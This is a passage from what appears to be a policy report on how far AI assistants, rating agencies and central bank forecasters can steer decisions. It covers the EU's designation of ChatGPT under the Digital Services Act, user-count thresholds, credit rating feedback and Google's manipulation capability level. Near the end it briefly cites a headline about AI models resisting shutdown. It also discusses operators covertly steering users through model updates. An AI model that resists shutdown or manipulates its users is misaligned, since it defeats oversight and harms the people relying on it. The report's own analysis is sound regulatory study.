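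Wen, Zhang and colleagues want engines to label answers that rely on commercially connected sources. Critics reply that such labels would be unreliable and would make people distrust accurate information, so the proposal limits labels to cases with a clear signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsored-content tag. This would reduce false alarms, but the Chinese network's articles are deliberately unlabelled, so the labels would mostly identify companies that were already open about their commercial ties. The e-book trial described earlier also gives little reason to expect labels to undo much of the influence.

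Looking for coordination seems more promising. Tang and colleagues found 188 accounts that published 1,185 articles naming the bicycle brand, which an engine could mistake for broad agreement. They recommend that engines treat pages from a coordinated group as one source, and that platforms screen accounts instead of individual articles. Articles are easy to change. After the March broadcast, the share of the network's Bilibili articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, as other formats took over. But strict filters may also remove small companies that describe their products honestly.

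Outside auditors could check whether such measures work by asking engines the same questions repeatedly and recording which products and sources appear. Wen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an audit through the engines' public APIs would cost between $50 and $300. At that price, auditors could repeat it every month, but they would still need a trial or the operator's data to find out how many people bought something because of the answers.

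## Do user counts pick out the most influential services?

A regulator has to decide which services auditors should test. In the EU, this depends largely on the number of users. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. User counts measure reach, so they can rank services differently from performative power, which measures how far a service's operator can steer its users.

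### How ChatGPT came under the strictest rules

The law requires online platforms and search engines to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI reports a figure for ChatGPT search, the features that look things up on the web. According to Search Engine Land, the figure was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period but still just below the threshold. The average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million, which OpenAI published that October (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) gives about 159 million for the six months to March 2026.

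On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, sets a January 2027 deadline for complying with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections and users' mental well-being. The latest user count in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold for designation.

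The threshold of 45 million is 10% of the EU's population. Under the article reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the Commission must reset it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. A service loses its designation after a full year below the threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* concluded that the threshold was adequate, but that generative AI might make it necessary to revisit the law's categories of service by November 2027.

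A six-month average lags behind a fast-growing service. ChatGPT search had probably passed 45 million monthly users before the end of March 2025, since it averaged 120.4 million over the next six months. Deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was caused a longer delay. The Commission designated its first 19 services about two months after the first user counts were due in 2023, but it took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a continuing debate over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine under a law that predates such assistants.

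The legal definition covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies. While the decision was pending, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is. Presumably the rules for the network would then have covered it.

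### Chats that don't search the web

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million search users as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. The designation names ChatGPT as a whole, but it is still unclear whether the new duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching.

A narrow reading has precedents. Reuters reported that in January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because its public channels had 51.7 million EU users, but left out the private messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine give Snapchat as a similar case. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also limits the rules to whichever of a company's services fall within their scope. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.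 In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, he argues for separating tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers, even when the answers start from a search.

Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raises a related difficulty in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The law covers intermediaries, which mostly pass on other people's content, but ChatGPT seems to write most of its own.

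The broad reading relies on the duty to assess risks from a service and its "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue could include the chat function. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the designation also lets the Commission investigate related systems where applicable. The broad reading fits the product better, because a change to the underlying model can alter ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches the web.

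The choice affects which kinds of influence are covered. In Tannenbaum's small test, ChatGPT searched the web for most commercial prompts but very few informational ones. If that pattern holds generally, a narrow reading would cover most shopping advice but miss most explanations of topics such as a medical condition or a tax. It could also miss the effects of an assistant's personality.

### Two services and one decision

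Suppose two services operate in the EU, which has about 450 million residents. Service A is a general assistant with 100 million users, and service B is a specialist adviser with 10 million. All of their users face the same decision, such as whether to fix a mortgage rate. A's operator could change the decisions of 1% of A's users by deploying another permitted version of the service, and B's operator could change the decisions of 20% of B's users in the same way.

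| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Above the 45 million threshold? | Yes | No |
| Power over its own users | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Decisions changed | 1 million | 2 million |
| Power over all residents | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |

B changes twice as many decisions as A but falls far below the threshold.

The average over each service's own users would also mislead a regulator. It leaves out how many users each service has, so it makes B look 20 times as powerful as A. An app that changed the decisions of 80% of its 1,000 users would have a higher average than either, but would change only 800 decisions.

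As in the earlier example of the town, the measure accounts for reach when the population is all residents. If neither service affects people who don't use it, A's power over residents is 100/450 × 0.01, or about 0.0022, and B's is 10/450 × 0.20, or about 0.0044. B now has twice A's power, just as it can change twice as many decisions.

Velez and colleagues found that a single open conversation had roughly twenty times as much effect per user as covert argument in everyday conversations, though the covert effect was too small to measure precisely. A specialist service devoted to a subject and a general assistant that seldom discusses it could differ in much the same way.

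The example favours B because it considers only one decision. A general assistant also advises people on their health, their shopping and their work. If A's operator could change 1% of its users' decisions on each of 50 such matters, it would change 50 million decisions, 25 times as many as B. This is a good reason to expect user counts to work reasonably well for general assistants, even though these assistants may have only a small effect on any one decision.

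The count also leaves out how much each person uses a service. Under the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), people count as active users of a search engine if they submit a query and see the results. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one restaurant recommendation a month therefore counts as much as someone who consults it about every purchase. Total hours of use might be a better guide to effects that grow with repeated use, such as attachment to an assistant.

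### A ceiling on influence

Unlike a trial, a user count gives an upper bound on a service's power. As long as a service affects only its own users, it can't change more people's answers to a yes/no question than it has users. A service with 45 million users can therefore have a power of at most 0.1 over the EU's residents, however persuasive it is. For B, the upper bound is 10/450, or about 0.022. A trial that measured B's 20% effect would establish a lower bound of 0.0044, so B's true power would lie between the two.

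The ceiling no longer holds when users make decisions for other people. Suppose 100,000 doctors use an assistant to help prescribe, and each treats 1,000 patients a year. The assistant has less than 1/400 of the users needed to reach the threshold, but it could influence the treatment of 100 million patients. An update that changed 2% of those treatments would affect 2 million people, as many as B. Forecasters raise the same problem, because far more people may act on a forecast than consult the forecaster directly.

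### What other laws use as a trigger

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model based on other criteria, including its benchmark performance, level of autonomy and number of registered users. Another is the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model.

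A developer can estimate the computing used in training before anyone uses the model, so this trigger can work much earlier than a user count. But computing predicts persuasiveness poorly. In the British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training was larger than the gain predicted from ten times as much computing. The duties also fall on the model's developer, so a company that built service B on someone else's model could make it much more persuasive with a new system prompt without taking on those duties.

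China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a description rather than a numerical threshold. Rules from 2018 apply this phrase to services such as forums, chat rooms and live streaming, and to any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to take particular actions.

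This wording comes closer to describing influence than a user count does, and it can cover a service from its first day. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how far the service moves people, and it leaves a lot to officials' judgment. It also concerns opinion and collective action, so it fits a political discussion app better than a service that steers individual purchases.

The EU's 2016 regulation on financial benchmarks uses a measure of dependence. A benchmark is a published figure, such as the interest rate Euribor, that contracts use to set payments. It can qualify as "critical" if the financial instruments, contracts and funds that refer to it are worth at least €500 billion. It can also qualify at €400 billion or more if it has few or no suitable substitutes and losing it would significantly harm financial stability or consumers, for example.

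The value of the contracts tied to a benchmark is a good guide to its influence because payments follow the benchmark automatically. If Euribor rises by 0.1 percentage points, the yearly interest on €500 billion of loans tied to it eventually rises by €500 million, and no borrower can ignore the change. People can ignore an assistant's advice, so the total value of the mortgages they discuss with it would be a poor guide to how many it could change. The value of purchases would be a much better guide to the influence of an agent that buys things without asking for approval.

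### The case for counting and the case for measuring

The legislators behind the Digital Services Act could have chosen a criterion for designation that tracks influence more closely than user numbers do. The General Court of the European Union dismissed Amazon's challenge to the designation of its online store (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025). Amazon had argued for "qualitative" criteria in addition to the number of users. The Commission had considered criteria based on a platform's social and economic effects, but concluded that they would require case-by-case decisions, create legal uncertainty, and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost.

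The judges could overturn the legislators' choice of user numbers only if it was manifestly inappropriate, so they did not have to decide whether it was the best available criterion. Amazon also claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a platform with more users. The judges replied that Amazon had offered no evidence for this, and that in any case more people can obtain the products on a platform with more users. This argument is sound for exposure but less relevant to influence, because two shops with the same number of visitors may differ greatly in how far they can change what people buy.

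Companies can still dispute a count. The Commission counted more than 83 million users for the fashion retailer Zalando, while Zalando claimed about 30 million, which would have put it below the threshold. The rules applied only to the part of its website where other companies sell their products, and Zalando estimated the number of users of that part from its sales. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission could count everyone because Zalando could not identify which visitors had seen other sellers' products. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method makes enforcement uneven. It has appealed to the Court of Justice, according to eucrim's *GC*.

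A threshold based on measured influence would give companies much more to dispute than one based on user counts. The law defines an active user in one sentence, but measuring influence requires decisions about the population, the outcome, the distance and the action set. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a test should exclude any system prompt that breaks its own published rules. Companies might also behave differently while a regulator was testing them. A regulator can use a count as soon as the first figures are published, whereas a trial would take weeks or months.

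The case for measuring influence instead of counting users is that influence is closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent. An assistant that mostly repeats what users already think can have the same user count as one that changes their minds, and an update can make an assistant twice as persuasive without changing its count. User counts also miss specialist services like B.

### Using a count to choose what to measure

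A regulator could use user counts to select services, then measure their influence to decide how closely to supervise them. The EU already takes a similar approach in the Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition, under which passing numerical thresholds creates a presumption that a company can try to rebut. Amazon favoured this kind of presumption over automatic designation.

If the count stayed at 45 million, service B would never be selected for measurement. The regulator should instead start from the smallest effect it wants to detect:

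minimum users = decisions changed / largest plausible share of users moved

Suppose the regulator wants to find every service that could change 2 million decisions of a given kind. In the e-book trial, a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. If no service could have a larger effect, the minimum for testing would be 2 million / 0.34, or about 5.9 million users, and the regulator would test B. With a minimum of 45 million users, it could miss services that change up to about 15 million decisions. The 34-point effect is only an illustration, since people may be harder to sway about a mortgage than about a free book, and a more persuasive chatbot might sway more people.

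Lowering the user threshold would mean testing more services, but the smaller ones would need much smaller trials. To change 1 million decisions, a service with 10 million users has to sway 10% of them, while one with 100 million has to sway only 1%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people in each group, compared with 39,000 for a rise to 51%. Measurement is therefore most practical for the medium-sized specialist services that a high threshold misses, and least practical for the largest assistants, which a user count identifies anyway.

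A low result should not release those assistants from the duties that come with size, because a trial gives only a lower bound. The safest rule would keep automatic designation at 45 million users and use measurements only to add duties. A company then couldn't escape supervision by citing one reassuring trial, and a service like B could be supervised if its measured effect was large.

The prescribing assistant, with 100,000 doctors, would fall below even a minimum of 5.9 million users. A regulator could instead count the decisions a service informs, such as treatments or loans, in fields where professionals decide for others, much as the benchmark rules count the value of contracts. It could also have the power to select a service for testing on its own initiative. That would bring back some of the legal uncertainty the Commission wanted to avoid, but the company would have less at stake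 if selection led only to a test and not directly to the full set of duties.

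## How are credit ratings and central bank forecasts governed?

Governments already supervise forecasters whose influence depends little on how many people consult them. Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and central banks publish forecasts of inflation and growth. Few households read either, but both affect the interest rates that households, companies and towns pay. Legislators rewrote the rules for rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, and central banks have been changing how they publish forecasts since the 1990s, so there is some evidence on what such rules achieve.

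### Ratings that help cause defaults

A downgrade can make a default more likely in several ways. Investors who trust the agency demand a higher interest rate. Some funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so they have to sell if the rating falls below it. Many loan contracts also contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or require early repayment if the borrower's rating falls. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers. A later study described by the American Accounting Association found that, among loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's performance, about 56% used credit ratings to set the rate, up from about 25% in the late 1990s.

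Suppose a company owes $100 million and can pay $8 million a year in interest. With a good rating, its interest is 6%, or $6 million a year, and it survives. With a poor rating, its interest is 10%, or $10 million a year, and it defaults. Whichever rating the agency gives turns out to be right, so both ratings are self-consistent, like the forecasts of a bank run discussed earlier.

Manso's model extends this to a company whose cash flow fluctuates. The agency wants only to be accurate, and the shareholders decide when to default. A lower rating raises the company's interest payments, so the shareholders default sooner, which justifies the lower rating. The model typically has several equilibria, ranging from a "soft" one with high ratings and few defaults to a "tough" one with low ratings and many defaults. The agency's ratings are accurate in both, but in Manso's main numerical example,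 bankruptcy costs amount to about 10% of the value of the company's assets in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one.

Some equilibria can be unstable, so a small piece of bad news may lead the agency to cut a rating by several grades at once. Competition between agencies can make matters worse, because if a borrower's interest rate depends on its lowest rating, only the equilibrium with the most defaults survives. The borrower then can't escape a low rating by getting a higher one elsewhere, whereas people in the earlier model of competing firms could escape a strict firm by going to its rival.

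Manso argues that agencies should consider the borrower's survival as well as the rating's accuracy, and that a small fee from the borrower would give them a reason to do so. Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that agencies are slower to downgrade companies whose borrowing costs would rise as a result. But the effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests that the agencies are protecting their own income at least as much as the borrower.

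Feedback can also spread through a whole market. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian, 2016) describes how agencies began downgrading mortgage securities in large numbers in July 2007, which set off fire sales. The US government rescued the insurer AIG before the agencies could cut its rating to junk. But the downgrades followed a rise in mortgage defaults, so we can't tell from the crisis alone how much of the damage the downgrades caused.

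### Moody's changes its scale

A change that Moody's made in 2010 largely avoids this problem. Until then, it had rated American municipal bonds, issued by towns, school districts and other local bodies, on a separate scale from company bonds. That spring it began moving about 70,000 municipal ratings to its global scale. Moody's (2010) published most of the conversion rules in advance and told investors not to treat the changes as upgrades, because its opinion of the borrowers had not changed. Under the rules, a town's general bonds would go up two grades if they were rated A2 and three if they were rated Baa2, while an Aaa rating would stay the same. Most housing and hospital bond ratings would also stay the same, because they already matched the global scale.

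Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared issuers whose ratings rose with issuers whose ratings did not, over the three years before and after the change. The interest rate on new bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points more for the upgraded issuers, which saves $4,500 a year on an average issue of $4.5 million. The average size of their issues also grew by 11% more. The rival agency S&P, which had always used a single scale, did not raise its ratings of the upgraded issuers relative to the others, which is good evidence that the upgraded issuers had not become safer.

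The researchers also estimate that if Moody's upgraded every issuer in one county and none in another, the first county's local government employment would grow by about 6% more, its private employment by about 3% more and its total wages by about 10% more. The wage estimate looks too large, because 3% more jobs would not normally bring 10% more pay. In the version they published in 2017, Adelino and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90 and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

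The new scale affected elections. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* (Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, 2022) found that a 10% increase in the share of a county's local governments with upgrades added 0.7 percentage points to the vote for the governor's party, compared with neighbouring counties. Moody's had no evident interest in who won. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* (Gillette, Samuels and Zhou, 2021) found that upgraded municipalities published less information afterwards. *Managing for Ratings* (Alanis, Payne and Picard, 2020) studied a similar change in S&P's criteria for companies and found that the upgraded companies paid less to borrow, took on more debt relative to equity and invested more.

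The Moody's change comes close to a direct measurement of performative power. The company deployed another permitted version of its system in a full launch rather than a small trial, without changing its view of the borrowers. Some issuers kept their old ratings and could serve as a comparison. The outcome here is the interest rate on a new bond. Upgraded issuers accounted for about 75% of the bond issues in the sample, so if the change did not affect the other issuers' rates, the average movement was 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 basis points, and P is at least that large.

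The assumption about the other issuers matters because the study measures only the gap between the two groups. Investors may have sold other municipal bonds to buy the upgraded ones, which would have raised the other issuers' rates. If that explained the whole gap, only a quarter of the issues would have changed, and the lower bound would be 2.5 basis points. Fitch, another large agency, recalibrated its municipal ratings at about the same time, which may also explain part of the effect.

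Researchers disagree about why investors reacted. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, conclude that investors still use ratings to judge risk, even where no regulation gives them a reason to. According to Houben's (2019) digest summary of the paper, ratings were most informative where investors had little other information. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* argues instead that investors were reacting to the grade itself, because Moody's had already published the rules for most bonds and the new ratings gave an attentive investor very little new information.

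The evidence test described earlier for assistants supports the objection, since the facts about each town had not changed. But the new prices may still have been more accurate. Municipal bonds had historically defaulted less often than company bonds with the same grade, and an investor who did not know this would have demanded too much interest from towns.

### The rules made after 2008

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) regulates agencies whose credit ratings are public or available by subscription. These agencies must register in the EU before banks, insurers and funds can use their ratings to satisfy EU rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised them since 2011.

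Several of the rules address conflicts of interest, which arise because the borrower usually pays for its own rating. Analysts can't negotiate fees, and their pay can't depend on how much revenue the agency earns from the companies they rate. Agencies also have to rotate analysts between clients. An investor with 5% or more of one agency can't own 5% or more of another. Anyone who wants a rating for a securitisation, a security built from a pool of loans, has to hire at least two independent agencies.

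Agencies must publish their methods and test them against past defaults. Before making a material change to its method, an agency must publish the proposal, explain its likely effects and take comments for a month. If it finds an error, it must immediately tell ESMA and the borrowers affected, and publish the error if it influenced any ratings.

The European Union added rules on the timing of government ratings in 2013, after its debt crisis drew attention to the subject. Each December, an agency must publish a calendar for the coming year, with no more than three dates for ratings that a government did not request. It must review government ratings at least every six months. It must publish them on a Friday after the EU's regulated markets close (Scope Ratings, 2025), so investors have a weekend to read the reasons before they can trade. An agency may depart from the calendar if its other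 legal duties require it, but must explain why.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the main regulator of credit rating agencies in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires an agency that applies to register to supply its methods and statistics on how its past ratings performed. The SEC examines registered agencies every year and publishes a summary, most recently in April 2026, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. In August 2026, the SEC refused to let one agency, Egan-Jones (2026), add asset-backed and government securities to the classes for which it is registered.

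Tougher rules did not necessarily make ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, found that after the American financial reform law of 2010, agencies gave companies lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. The researchers attribute this to agencies becoming more protective of their reputations. False warnings are a particular concern where feedback is strong, because they can raise a borrower's costs and so make default more likely.

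### Did reliance fall?

Part of the agencies' influence came from the law. From 1975, American regulators let banks and other institutions satisfy some rules by holding highly rated securities. Thomas McGuire, then an executive at Moody's, complained in 1995 that borrowers were now paying agencies for "a license from a government" instead of credibility with investors. Section 939A of the 2010 law ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and find alternatives.

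Soroushian reports that regulators had rewritten most of these rules by 2016. But the SEC was still replacing references to ratings in June 2023, according to a statement by commissioner Lizarraga (2023). The substitutes have their own weaknesses. Earlier international bank rules had divided company bonds into four levels of risk, but the new American rules used only one, so banks gained no regulatory benefit from holding safer bonds. For mortgage securities, state insurance regulators replaced ratings with estimates from models run by the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock, and by 2015 BlackRock was the only supplier. This made insurers less dependent on rating agencies but dependent on another company's predictions. The same regulators kept using ratings for most other bonds.

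Under EU law, banks, insurers and funds must not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. They must assess credit risk themselves, and their supervisors must check how they do it. The same law set a goal of deleting ratings from EU rules by January 2020 if suitable alternatives existed, but EU bank capital rules still use ratings.

Investors' own contracts moved the other way, referring to ratings more often. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (2023) searched the investment rules of bond funds for such references. The share of funds with one rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020 in America, and from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021 in Europe. The count includes terms such as "investment grade", the usual name for the higher grades, so these funds don't necessarily all follow a particular agency. But funds that promise to hold investment-grade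 bonds had 96% of their company-bond holdings in those grades, so a downgrade below investment grade still puts pressure on them to sell.

Two likely reasons are that no other measure of risk is as cheap and widely understood, and that funds compete for customers by promising limits that outsiders can check. Legislators could remove ratings from their own rules, but they did not give investors a better way to specify risk in contracts.

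### Forecasts that inform and forecasts that commit

A central bank, unlike a rating agency, can often act to make its own forecast come true. In 2012, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, led by Jeffrey Campbell, distinguished two kinds of statement about future interest rates. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only predicts what the bank will do. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, commits the bank to act.

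The same words can have opposite effects depending on whether people take them as a prediction or a promise. In August 2011, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) announced that it expected economic conditions to warrant exceptionally low interest rates at least through mid-2013. A company that read this as the Fed predicting a weak economy might have cancelled an investment, while one that read it as a promise to keep borrowing cheap even after a recovery might have invested more. The two reactions could cancel out in an average.

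Measuring how far such statements move people is hard because the bank and its audience see much of the same news. In a 2018 paper, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson examined interest rates in the half hour around Fed announcements. When an announcement pushed rates up unexpectedly, professional forecasters tended to raise their forecasts of economic growth. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since higher rates slow the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that the announcements reveal the Fed's view of the economy, and that forecasters take a rate rise as a sign that the Fed is optimistic. Economists call this the Fed information effect.

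Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson challenged this explanation in 2023. Suppose a strong jobs report appears a week before a Fed meeting. It leads forecasters to raise their growth forecasts and the Fed to raise rates by more than investors expected. The rate surprise and the higher forecasts then occur together, though neither caused the other. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for economic news published before each meeting, the evidence for an information effect largely disappeared. They also asked the forecasters how they respond to Fed announcements, and the answers gave the effect little support. Their explanation of why professional forecasters revise their forecasts seems more convincing than the information effect. It also shows why the Moody's recalibration is such useful evidence, because those ratings changed without any news about the borrowers.

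Households follow economic news less closely, but a randomised trial shows that a central bank's messages can shift their expectations. In a 2022 paper, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber asked nearly 20,000 Americans what inflation they expected, then gave randomly chosen groups different information. Reading the Fed's full policy statement moved expectations about as much as reading a single sentence giving its 2% inflation target. Reading a newspaper article about the same meeting had about half that effect. The effects faded over the following months.

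The trial compares messages that the Fed could plausibly send, so it resembles a test of different versions of an assistant. It shares the main weakness of the political persuasion trials, because the researchers showed the messages to people who would probably never have read them otherwise.

### When a public forecast crowds out private judgement

Even an honest and reasonably informative public forecast might do harm. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued this in 2002, using a model in which people want to be right about the economy but also want to act as others do, like investors who buy what they expect others to buy. Each person has some private information and sees the same public forecast. Because everyone knows that everyone else has seen the forecast, it is a better guide to other people's behaviour than to the economy, and people give it too much weight.

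The weight they give the public forecast is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

where α is the precision of the forecast (one divided by the variance of its error), β is the precision of each person's private information, and r is how much they care about matching others, from 0 to 1. Suppose private information has a precision of 1, the forecast has a precision of 1/8, and r is 0.75. Someone who cared only about being right would give the forecast a weight of 1/9. People in the model give it 1/3. The average squared error of their actions is 1.33, compared with 1 if there were no forecast, because the errors in the forecast affect everyone at once.

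Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model supports publishing. Making the forecast more precise can increase the error only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information, which is implausible for a central bank with a large staff of economists. If the forecast is at least as precise as private information, publishing it is always better than withholding it. In the example, raising the forecast's precision to 1 reduces the average squared error to 0.68.

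Svensson's reply is persuasive about central banks but less reassuring about a forecaster whose audience is much larger than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin separately warned in 2005 that a central bank, which learns about the economy from market prices, learns less from them if investors are mostly repeating its own forecast. The developer of an influential AI forecaster could have the same problem if it trained its system on market prices or human forecasts that the system's own output had already shaped.

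### Calendars, fan charts and the Bernanke review

Central banks limit both how and when their officials can influence markets. The Fed holds eight regular policy meetings a year and announces the dates well in advance. Its officials stop speaking publicly about the economy and monetary policy from the second Saturday before each meeting until the meeting is over. The European Central Bank has a similar quiet period of a week. These rules let investors know when to expect news and prevent officials from giving some of them an early hint in a speech.

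Central banks also publish how uncertain their forecasts are. Since 1996, the Bank of England has drawn its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with bands that widen further into the future. The Fed publishes the average size of past forecasting errors next to its policymakers' projections, and releases its staff's forecasts after about five years.

The chair of the Fed testifies before Congress twice a year, and a committee of the British Parliament regularly questions the Bank of England's policymakers. If British inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why and saying what the Bank will do.

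British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had predicted a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His report, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had made similar errors. He criticised the Bank's outdated software and made twelve recommendations. One was to drop the fan charts, which he thought conveyed little to the public. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead, such as what would happen to interest rates if energy prices rose again.

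The review also questioned how much emphasis the Bank placed on its central forecast, which assumed that interest rates would follow the path investors expected. If the forecast showed inflation falling to 1.5%, investors could infer that the Bank thought rates should be lower than they had expected. They would then expect lower rates, and the forecast's assumption would no longer hold. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand avoid this by publishing the rate path they themselves expect to choose, which makes their forecasts closer to self-consistent.

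### Which rules could carry over to AI services?

Rules on analysts' pay, consultation on new methods, publication calendars and quiet periods limit what the predictor can publish and when. The EU's ban on mechanical reliance, the removal of ratings from American regulations and warnings about uncertainty affect how much others rely on it.

Legislators had the most success in reducing reliance where the law had created it. Few laws require anyone to consult an AI assistant, so legislators have little to repeal, but they could avoid writing new reliance into law. If a bank could meet its legal duties by following an AI forecaster's estimate of risk, the forecaster would gain power over every bank that took this easier route. That power would be hard to take away later without a good substitute.

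The comparison works best for AI forecasters that publish probabilities, because everyone can see the same dated number and later check it against the outcome. It is weaker for assistants and answer engines, whose answers are private. EU rating law exempts unpublished ratings produced for one customer, and a similar exemption for AI would cover nearly every conversation. Private ratings may also be less reliable. A press article reproduced in a submission to ESMA describes a study by American insurance regulators in which confidential ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average than the regulators' own assessments. Kroll, one of those agencies, called the research "statistically unsound".

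Personalised answers are harder to check than credit ratings. Each agency gives a bond one rating, and after enough years it can count how many bonds of each grade defaulted. An assistant may give a thousand users different advice about their mortgages, and often no later event shows whether the advice was right. The duty to make an independent assessment is also easier to impose on a bank, which has analysts and a supervisor, than on someone who asked the assistant because they could not assess the mortgage themselves.

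Assistants also answer continuously, so they can't hold an answer until markets close on Friday, as a rating agency can hold a rating. But the operator can schedule updates to the model or its system prompt, which are the closest equivalent to a change of rating method. It could publish material changes a month ahead and invite comments, as EU rating agencies must. It could also release an update in stages, as Moody's did when it moved local governments to the new scale by state or group of states. That would give outside researchers another staggered launch to study. A fixed notice period would delay repairs to dangerous faults, so the operator would need an exception like the one that lets agencies depart from their calendar for government ratings if they explain why.

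## What do AI risk assessments ask about influence today?

An EU rating agency must explain the likely effects of a new method before adopting it. The nearest equivalent for AI companies is the safety framework, in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cover manipulation in their frameworks, but they focus on what outsiders might do with a model, such as running fake accounts before an election, and much less on how far the company itself could steer its users by changing the model.

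### Google's capability level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" could reasonably follow. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

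The definition gives no numerical threshold. To show that a model had reached the level, researchers would have to run a trial in which people make a decision that matters, measure what participants do as well as what they believe, and compare them with people who had no generative AI. They would then have to estimate how much harm the measured shift would cause among everyone exposed to the model.

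According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google's tests for this level include human participants. The Gemini 3 Pro trials described earlier are an example. But such experiments can't test for real harm directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so the researchers used small stakes as an indicator of larger ones.

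Google also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches the level. When a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the level and plans a response. If Google judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may simply change the threshold. Before general release, a model that reaches the level needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

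"Additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. That baseline suits Google's concern about misuse by outsiders, because a model that persuades no better than a leaflet gives a propagandist little help, but it is the wrong baseline for steering capacity. Suppose a slanted leaflet and a slanted assistant would each move people 10 points towards fixed-rate mortgages. Compared with the leaflet, the assistant adds nothing. But an operator that switched its assistant from neutral answers to slanted ones would move everyone who asked about mortgages by 10 points, without having to distribute leaflets.

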